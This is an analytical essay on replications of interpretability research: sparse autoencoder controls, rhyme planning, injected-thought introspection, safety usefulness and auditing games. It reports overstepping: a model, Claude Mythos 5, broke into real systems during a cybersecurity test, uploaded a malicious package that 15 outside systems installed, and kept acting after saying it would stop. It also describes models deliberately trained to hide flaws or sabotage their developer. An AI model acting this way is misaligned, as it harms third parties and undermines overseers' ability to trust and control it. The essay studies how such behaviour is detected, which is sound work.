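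Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to improve on single neurons, and Anthropic's 2023 paper on them included a good control. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a copy with random weights, and found that automatic interpretability scores clearly separated the two. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol repeated the comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

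The researchers trained SAEs on each Pythia model and on several randomised versions of it. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. It then judged whether marked words in text excerpts fitted each explanation, a test called fuzzing. As a further control, the researchers replaced the numbers that normally represent each word in the trained model with random noise, which differed every time the word appeared.

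The scores on the noise were close to chance, as they should be. In the smallest models, random weights gave fairly low scores, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But the gap between trained and random weights narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest one their scores overlapped. A high average score from a large model is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

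A network that has learned nothing can still have interpretable features, and Heap and colleagues suggest that their structure comes from the text. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. For example, a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to explain but doesn't require a trained network.

Heap and colleagues' other measurement, of whether each feature responded to one particular token or to many, supports this. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The standard scores miss this difference. The paper also mentions earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered much more from trained networks than from random ones. It concludes that the scores are "useful but insufficient", which is a milder claim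 than "SAEs find structure in noise", as a hasty reader might summarise it.

A second control randomises the SAE and leaves the language model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on open Gemma and Llama models while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. The handicapped SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

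| Measure | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the three "random" designs, training could still move each feature's direction, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. That leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results show that the usual measures are poor at separating a fully trained SAE from a restricted one, but not that the restricted one had learned nothing.

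Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type found nearly all of them and the others almost none. Real activations may not resemble these, but the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features they are made of.

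Fuzzing also has a weakness. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, the decoy excerpts for one GPT-2 SAE have more marked words than the genuine ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Chen found that a rule that only counts marked words, given the number in the decoys, is right 97 per cent of the time. The language models that had read the explanations were right 84 per cent of the time. But when Chen removed the difference in counts and rescored the excerpts with one of those models, its accuracy hardly changed, so that model had apparently not relied on the difference. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong.

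### The same data with a different seed

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a "seed". If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for encoders and once for decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

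By this standard, two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

The instability varies between SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs and an older training recipe, found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirm that the older recipe is more stable. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger SAEs reduced it. The unshared features scored lower on average, but many had good explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

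These results are further evidence against the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating its features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". A concept missing from those features may still be present in the model. Barez and colleagues now list instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs. Whether SAEs are useful anyway depends on how they compare with simpler methods.

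### Rhymes in open models

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme at the line break, before writing the line. This finding is a good one to retest because it specifies a position. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of "planning at the line break". A position is "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if copying activations into it from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output. Anthropic's claim is the stronger, causal one.

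The finding held in at least one open model. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, *What's the plan?* identifies a feature for words that rhyme with "night". The feature tends to be active on the last word of the first line and at the line break, and steering at those two positions can change the rhyme. It isn't active at the end of the second line, when there is no longer a rhyme to find. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, has a feature for the same sound, but it isn't selectively active at the line break, and steering there didn't work.

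Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced circuits for up to 100 couplets in each of several Qwen 3 models. Ameisen is the first author of Anthropic's paper on the method. In the larger models they found a clear circuit, but it works differently from the one in Claude. These models start the second line "with little planning". Features for the required sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", become active at the end of the first line and activate similar features in the second, which stay active until the model produces a rhyming word. The model seems to carry the sound forward without selecting a particular word in advance.

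The harshest retest so far is Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six publicly available transcoders. Jacopin divided Anthropic's result into three claims: an intervention works at only one position, this position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there.

The first claim held in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, but the position was almost always the last token before the rhyme, where improvising would produce the same result. Only two combinations had an effect large enough to change what the model writes. Random features tended to have their greatest effect at the same place, though a far smaller one, so the location is partly generic. Jacopin also ran the same procedure on a Gemma model with random or scrambled weights as a control, and the spike disappeared.

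Neither of the other two claims held. Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks and found no sign that features for the coming rhyme were unusually common there. When he steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but its effect lasted only one token.

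The cause might have been the transcoders, which are much smaller than Anthropic's, or Jacopin's way of choosing features. He picked those that push the model towards rhyming words, while Anthropic traced back from a finished line. So he also ran a version without a transcoder, copying all the activations at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This makes the tools a much less likely explanation and leaves the size of the models as the obvious one. Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". In an earlier study, he had described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's, but he now points out that it confirmed only the first of the three claims.

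Readers can accept both results. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well choose some rhymes at the line break, as Gemma 2 9B seems to do, while smaller models mostly don't. But model size doesn't fully explain the retests, since Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen models didn't follow Claude's pattern either, and *What's the plan?* also attributes a form of planning to some much smaller models. The claim that "language models plan their rhymes" is therefore too general, but this work doesn't address the narrower claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the original experiment on the original model.

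Circuit tracing as a method has held up better than this finding. Hanna and Ameisen used it on another company's models and found circuits they could interpret, although those circuits supported a different explanation of rhyming.

### "Do you detect an injected thought?"

In October 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether Claude can report on its own activations. The current version is by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose author was also the first author of the Dallas paper. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector v for bread. He then added this vector to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

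h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, say yes, and only then name the concept. Another Claude model graded the answers.

Claude Opus 4.1's peak success rate was about 20 per cent, at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", says "failures of introspection remain the norm", and warns that the model may make up the rest of what it says about the experience. He doesn't claim that Claude is conscious.

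Lindsey also ran several controls. Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, so he repeated the injections while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model said yes no more often than it did without an injection. The model reported random vectors only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. An injected concept such as bread might also lead the model to claim a detection because that lets it mention bread. When Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 per cent.

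Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment at the University of Texas at Austin on two of the largest open models, with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. These are their results for the best layer, averaged over strengths and leaving out incoherent answers:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
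| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

This is a successful replication by an independent team, on models from other companies, with 16 times as many concepts. With no false alarms in n trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3 per cent for Lindsey's 100 trials, 6 per cent for Llama's 50 and 10 per cent for Qwen's 30. Llama and Qwen both had detection rates well above these limits.

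The finding that models can name the injected concept replicated less well. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept mainly because the injection makes it likely to talk about that concept. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen answered, it named the right concept far less often.

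Lederman and Mahowald also used harder controls. Like Lindsey, they found little sign that injection makes a model say yes to plain questions, but it did make Qwen say yes more often to questions that resembled the real one. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether a *different* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself, which suggests that much of the apparent detection there was a bias created by the wording. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the comparison was cleanest, it still said yes more often to the real question, so they conclude that some detection is genuine. They interpreted the different-model control differently in an earlier version of their paper, and they explain why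 they changed their minds.

The fullest response from Anthropic's side is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote. The paper also studied open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, and found moderate detection with no false alarms under several wordings of the prompt. Other wordings gave worse results, and the model reported thoughts that weren't there when continuing a dialogue between two named characters or writing a story.

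Their most telling control was a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one, so it could not tell the two apart. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought this version better at introspection than the finished model. The researchers also tracked the ability to detect injections through the training of OLMo, another open model, and found that it appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

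They also tested whether detection is just a push towards answering "yes". If it depended on a single direction in the activations, replacing that part of an easily detected concept with the same part of a rarely detected one should make the first as hard to detect as the second. Detection fell from 66 to 39 per cent, not to the 9 per cent seen for concepts that usually went unnoticed. Replacing everything *except* that direction had a similar effect, so the signal must be spread over several directions. They traced detection to features that respond to the disturbance and switch off others that would have produced a "no".

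The two teams nearly agree about naming. Macar and colleagues find that naming uses largely separate mechanisms in later layers, and they are not surprised that a model can say "bread" after someone has added a bread direction. This makes Lindsey's 20 per cent harder to interpret, because his criterion combined naming with a much more interesting ability.

The evidence for the claim is weaker in small models. Hahami and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and also asked it questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), they conclude that stronger injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, not more sensitive to the injection itself. But the same model did better on a question where a bias toward yes wouldn't help. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), they injected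 a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. For injections at early layers, the model was right well above chance. They leave open whether Lindsey's result needs a larger model or stricter controls.

A random vector may still be an inadequate control. Researchers usually match it to the concept vector in size, but Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that two disturbances of equal size can damage the computation by very different amounts, so a model might be reporting the damage. Ferrara also cites a critique by Singh and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, and who suspect that models detect anomalies in general without any special access to themselves. Another of Lindsey's experiments provides contrary evidence. When a concept was injected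 over the words of a sentence, Claude could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so it wasn't simply mistaking one for the other.

How much of this counts as "introspective awareness" depends partly on the definition. Lindsey's requires the model to register something about its own state before it answers, and he allows that this may be only that a thought was unusual. The retests on large models support him by that standard. Most readers of the title will also expect the model to be able to tell what it is thinking about, which is the claim with the weakest support.

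### The retests side by side

| Claim | Retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 explains more than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons well | Huang and colleagues: new texts and interventions, same model | Far better than random pairings, but many errors; little causal effect |
| GPT-4's explanations predict neuron activity | Chen: OpenAI's released data | Average score repeated; a rule that ignores the explanation scored higher |
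| Interpretability scores separate trained from random networks | Heap and colleagues: random weights, open models | Held in the smallest models, failed in the largest |
| Good SAE scores mean meaningful features | Korznikov and colleagues: partly random SAEs | Failed; handicapped SAEs scored almost as well |
| An SAE finds the model's own features | Paulo and Belrose: new seeds | 30 to 42% shared with newer SAEs, more with an older recipe |
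| A model picks its rhyme at the line break | *What’s the plan?*, Hanna and Ameisen, Jacopin: open models | Held in Gemma 2 9B; not found in Llama 3.1 8B or four small models; little planning in larger Qwen models |
| A model can detect an injected concept | Lederman and Mahowald, Macar and colleagues: large open models | Held, but sensitive to wording |
| The same, in a small model | Hahami and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | Original test failed; a different test gave partial support |
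| A model can identify the injected concept | Lederman and Mahowald: large open models | Weak; wrong guesses were mostly "apple" in one model |

Counting the rows does not give a meaningful replication rate for company interpretability research, because people retest claims that are famous, seem doubtful, or suit the models and tools they can get. A claim about a model's ordinary grammar features may be sound and never attract a second study. Failures are also easier to publish than dull confirmations, and several rows test different parts of one original paper, so they aren't independent. Small open models are over-represented because they are cheap to run, which counts unfairly against any ability that appears only in large ones.

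## Testing the claim that a method is useful for safety

A finding can hold up under replication and strict controls and still do nothing to make a model safer. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on text about lying, and show that strengthening it makes the model lie. They have discovered something about the model, but a company that wants to catch its model lying also needs to know how many lies the feature would miss, how often it would falsely flag harmless text, such as a crime novel, and whether a cheaper method, such as having a second model read the conversation, would work as well.

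The last question calls for a baseline:

added value = result with the new method − result with the best simpler method

Testers must try both methods on the same examples and put real effort into each. If a feature catches 90 per cent of lies and an ordinary probe catches 95 per cent with the same number of false alarms (both figures are invented), the feature may be genuine, but the company should use the probe.

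Researchers also have to choose the task before they look through the SAE's features. An SAE can have millions of features, and researchers who browse them first will nearly always find something to show. Critics call this working under the streetlight, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. If researchers choose the task first, the method can fail at it, so a success is stronger evidence that the method is useful.

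### What the May 2024 release showed

Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs used a one-layer network, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model in practical use. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use.

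The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It also responded to the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it, though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. They then clamped the feature, which means holding its strength at a fixed value c whatever the input. In effect, this changes the activations h to

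h′ = h + (c − z)f

where z is the feature's natural strength and f is its direction. They set c to ten times the highest strength they had recorded. Asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Strengthening a feature until the model claims to be a bridge gives good evidence that the feature's label fits and that its direction affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about normal use, where the feature never gets near that strength. Making a model claim to be a bridge doesn't solve a problem anyone had, so the demonstration doesn't show that the method is useful.

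The researchers also looked for features related to harm. Clamping an "unsafe code" feature made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. A "sycophantic praise" feature made it flatter a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". With a "scam email" feature set to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam it would normally have refused to write.

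Each of those interventions made the model behave worse, but one experiment made it behave better. When a user tells the model to forget a word, it claims to have done so, although it can't forget something that is still in its input. Strengthening a feature for internal conflict made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This experiment is the closest the paper comes to a safety application, and it used one simple prompt.

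Using a feature to monitor for dangerous behaviour would also require measuring whether the feature is active when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues tested the reverse. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features, and the strong activations fitted the labels very well, so when one of these features is strongly active, its concept is almost certainly present. They say they found the other direction harder to measure, and they left it to future work. We can't assume that a feature is active whenever its concept is present, because Huang and colleagues found that even the best of GPT-4's explanations covered only half of the texts that activated a neuron.

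### What Anthropic said about safety

Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety" and that many seem only "plausibly" useful. They caution that a feature for AI threatening humanity doesn't mean the model has malicious goals. They also think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding the rest with their current method would take more computing power than training the model did. This matters for safety because a monitor built on an SAE can only detect concepts that the SAE has learned.

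Anthropic begins the companion post, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, with similar care, writing that the discovery "could, in future, help us make AI models safer". It says only that it "might be possible" to use the techniques to monitor models for deception, steer them away from bias or remove dangerous knowledge. But one sentence in the post is stronger than its counterpart in the paper. In the paper, Templeton and colleagues describe "one hope", that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looked safe in training will be safe in use. They add that researchers would first need to know that the analysis holds on unfamiliar inputs. In the post, Anthropic writes that the techniques "can provide" such a test set and leaves out this condition.

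A few paragraphs later, Anthropic writes that it still has to show that the features can improve safety, so anyone who reads to the end will find the overclaim corrected. At least one news outlet, Axios, kept the hedge. *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) said the work raised the prospect of programs that "might some day" be easier to understand and control.

The label "safety-relevant features" probably misled readers more than any full sentence did. The researchers use it for features plausibly connected with ways AI could cause harm, but readers can easily take it to mean "features that help with safety".

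### Ten predictions and a score of −0.74

Stephen Casper, who later suggested that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the "black box" statement, made ten predictions about this paper on 5 May 2024, sixteen days before it came out. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves his list with the original probabilities. LoRA, which appears in the table, is a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights.

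| What the paper would do | Probability | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Met | +0.01 |
| 2. Strengthen or weaken hand-picked features | 95% | Met | +0.05 |
| 3. Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Met | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat LoRA | 20% | Not met | −0.20 |
| 5. Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | Not met | −0.20 |
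| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | Not met | −0.25 |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | Not met | −0.05 |
| 8. Use an SAE to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | Not met | −0.15 |
| 9. Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | Not met | −0.10 |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | Not met | −0.05 |

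The points go to the paper, not the forecaster. If Casper gave something a probability of p, the paper gains 1 − p points for doing it and loses p for not doing it. The three successes add 0.26 and the seven failures subtract 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of successes, 3, minus the 3.74 that Casper expected on average, which is the sum of the ten probabilities.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. It had, but by less than its negative score suggests. The first three events, which he thought likely, happened, and the other seven, which he thought unlikely, did not. If the ten events were independent, his probabilities gave a 33 per cent chance that none of the seven would happen. They also made the actual outcome the most likely combination, at about 25 per cent. The events were surely not independent, as Casper acknowledged about a similar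 list he made later, so these figures are rough, but a score of −0.74 is still unremarkable for this outcome.

The list is more informative than the score. Casper pointed out in advance that earlier interpretability papers had already done the first three things, and that none of the three would show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques. For several of the remaining items, he named the method an SAE would have to beat, such as LoRA or simply screening the training data. He also noted that the fourth and fifth wouldn't really be interpretability, so a paper could have raised its score without explaining anything about the model.

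The question on Manifold was whether anyone would achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no". This is only weak evidence against SAEs, because a "yes" needed five of the seven hard items within a year, and the person who set the question presumed that this hadn't happened and waited briefly for objections.

### The charge of "safety washing"

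On the day the paper appeared, Casper called its experiments brilliant and its insights interesting. He also wrote that he was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's recent approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did. By "safety washing" he meant research that wins a company credit for safety with the press, the public and governments without helping engineers make a system safer. He criticized the paper for using hand-picked examples, lacking comparisons with other methods, and leaving out earlier warnings such as the one from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

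Several readers replied that scaling was itself the result. People had seriously doubted that SAEs would work on large models, and the answer affected whether the applications on Casper's list were worth trying. Outsiders could try some of those applications later on open models, but they couldn't run the scaling experiment. This reply is strong, and it exposes a weakness in the score, which gave a paper no credit for an achievement that wasn't on the list.

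Others pointed out that the researchers had stated the limits of their work, and Casper agreed. One reader then asked whether the steering experiments already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen their edits after looking at the features and had no baseline for comparison.

Templeton and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with a baseline in only a few cases. For each, they built a direction from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature, subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But a probe made from so few examples is a weak baseline, and the researchers say it "remains to be seen" whether the SAE's advantage matters in practice.

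Casper's criticism of the evidence was sound, and the researchers largely concede it in the paper. His suspicion about their motives has much less support, because researchers who wanted credit for a safety tool they didn't have would be unlikely to write that they had not shown any feature to be useful.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The comparisons Casper wanted appeared in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that any AI company cares about. They were most interested in generalisation, so they tested the probes on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They had expected SAEs to help because a probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the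 activations.

The ordinary probes performed best, with nearly perfect results. This and parallel work led the team to put less effort into basic research on SAEs. One member later said that slightly worse results from the SAEs would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested they had failed to find the right concept. Others on the team disagreed about how much to conclude from a single task.

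*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) shows how a baseline can change a conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for three jobs: spotting misleading correlations in a dataset, detecting poor-quality data, and training probes that read several tokens at once. The researchers then tried simple methods without an SAE and got similar results. Without this comparison, they could have reported three successes, each backed by a real experiment.

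In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat the baselines even under difficult conditions, where SAEs were most likely to help. They also warn that a better reconstruction score may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. They do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other purposes. Their study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

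Those two studies concern detection, whereas *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, the technique used in the Golden Gate demonstration. A language model judges how well each method gets a model to include a chosen concept, such as cake, in its answers. The paper's subtitle gives the result, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The obvious baseline for the Golden Gate feature would have been a prompt asking the model to play the bridge, which most chatbots will do.

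Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later partly rebutted that result in *Steering LLMs?*. They found that SAEs come close to LoRA's performance on AxBench when researchers use a supervised procedure to select and label the features. Some of the earlier gap therefore came from using the wrong features, and critics of a method, like its enthusiasts, need to check that they have used it properly. But SAEs still didn't outperform LoRA, which is a standard technique. The supervised procedure also gives up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they start without a list of concepts.

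Interpretability may still be useful for safety. Linear probes are interpretability tools, and Smith and colleagues describe them as very good and say they take little compute. Kramár and colleagues studied probes as monitors for production models, with mixed results. The simpler tool may be the useful one, even if it is less exciting to announce than a method said to map the model's mind.

### Looking for a flaw nobody has described

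DeepMind's test favoured probes in one respect, because the testers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Templeton and colleagues claim that SAEs can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, they say they might not have predicted the role of the "internal conflict" feature in the forgetting experiment.

An auditing game tests whether a method is useful for safety. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The team has fixed the right answer in advance, so the investigators can fail, and the team can compare tools by giving the investigators different ones.

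Anthropic ran a blind game in 2025 with a model that it had deliberately misaligned. One of the researchers later cited the game as a reason to think less of SAEs, because semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good baseline. The researcher concluded from such results that success on a task is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed if a simple method can also solve it, and that tasks where interpretability beats the alternatives are rarer than people had assumed.

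A newer tool has done better on a similar test. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Anthropic's researchers gave NLAs to auditing agents, which are AI systems that carry out investigations themselves, and had them examine a model that the company had deliberately misaligned for earlier research. The agents found the root cause more effectively than the baselines did, and they didn't need the training data, which semantic search depends on and an outside auditor might never see. This is much better evidence of usefulness than the Golden Gate Bridge example, because the task came from earlier work, the agents didn't know the answer and the researchers compared the tool with alternatives. However, the test covered only one model, and Anthropic both built the tool and ran the test.

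A broader comparison, of 13 sets of auditing tools on models with hidden flaws, was less favourable. The agents that succeeded most often used "black-box" tools, in which a second model helps to generate varied prompts and nobody looks at the activations. Interpretability tools did help with models that had learned their flaw from synthetic documents, but those models were the easiest to audit by any method. The gains did not carry over to models that had learned the flaw from example conversations. A company that tested its tool only on the easier models could still truthfully announce that the tool helps to uncover hidden flaws.

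In another game, Anthropic tested whether its own alignment audit would expose models trained to sabotage the company. Researchers trained three versions of an internal model to do this, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. They call these saboteurs "overt" because the models were not trained to avoid detection. Catching one would be reassuring, but it would be weaker evidence that an audit could catch a model that was trying to hide.

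### Readings of what a model was "thinking"

Companies have also begun to use internal readings to describe a particular model's state of mind in incident reports and system cards (documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests). *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's NLA release, reports that the method registered "this is an evaluation" on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations with users. The second figure limits how often the NLA raises a false alarm on ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how often that happens on coding problems. Benchmark problems often look like tests, so an NLA might write "this is an evaluation" because of how the text reads, whatever the model is computing. Anthropic accepts that NLAs can confabulate, or produce plausible but untrue explanations.

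The most consequential use so far was in September 2026, when Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) that the internet it could see was a simulation.

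Whether the model believed this affects how worrying the incident is. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), relied largely on what the model had written and took its stated belief at face value. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Reading the model's internals is attractive here because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge.

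Most of the September argument nevertheless rests on transcripts and experiments with them. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model kept acting outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time with or without these signs. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the live internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload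 it.

None of these experiments requires looking at activations, and together they give good reason to think that the model read the evidence in a biased way. One weakness is that other language models graded most of the outputs, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

The internal readings came from NLAs and from a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. For the NLA results on follow-up answers, Anthropic counted a signal as stable if at least three of five repeated readings each contained ten or more tokens that suggested rationalisation.

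| Internal reading | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens: words such as "probably" while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA: "this is real" during actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given with the figure |
| NLA: rationalising when Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given with the figure |
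| NLA: rationalising when another model said it would not attack real targets, but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

As with the injected thoughts, these numbers are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, and Anthropic gives none. The nearest substitute is the 8.2 per cent in the first row. If that is how often the lens flags positions when there is no hidden doubt about the simulation, then about seven in ten of the flagged positions are unrelated to such doubt. An NLA that wrongly produced "this is real" on one action in ten would account for 23 of the 44 cases in the second row, and one that did so on one in five would account for all of them. A false-positive rate of 4 per cent would be enough to explain the third row.

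The last row includes a proper control, but probably a small one. The other model said in 225 answers that it would not attack real targets, and it carried on in 210 of them, leaving 15 in which it did not. Anthropic may also have used answers to other questions. If it used only those 15, and rationalising were just as common among them, a search would still find no cases about half the time.

Anthropic mostly describes this evidence in suitably modest terms. It calls the readings "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" and says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. It also acknowledges that the result may have a harmless explanation. A model writing an argument for continuing is literally "building a justification for continuing", so the NLA may only be describing the text. Anthropic is less careful in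 one chart heading, which says that NLAs "imply rationalization", and people who see the chart without the article will miss the word "weakly".

Outsiders can check the transcript evidence much more thoroughly than the NLA evidence. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the model's reasoning and ask other models to judge the same evidence. Outsiders need Anthropic's help to run an NLA on Mythos 5. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

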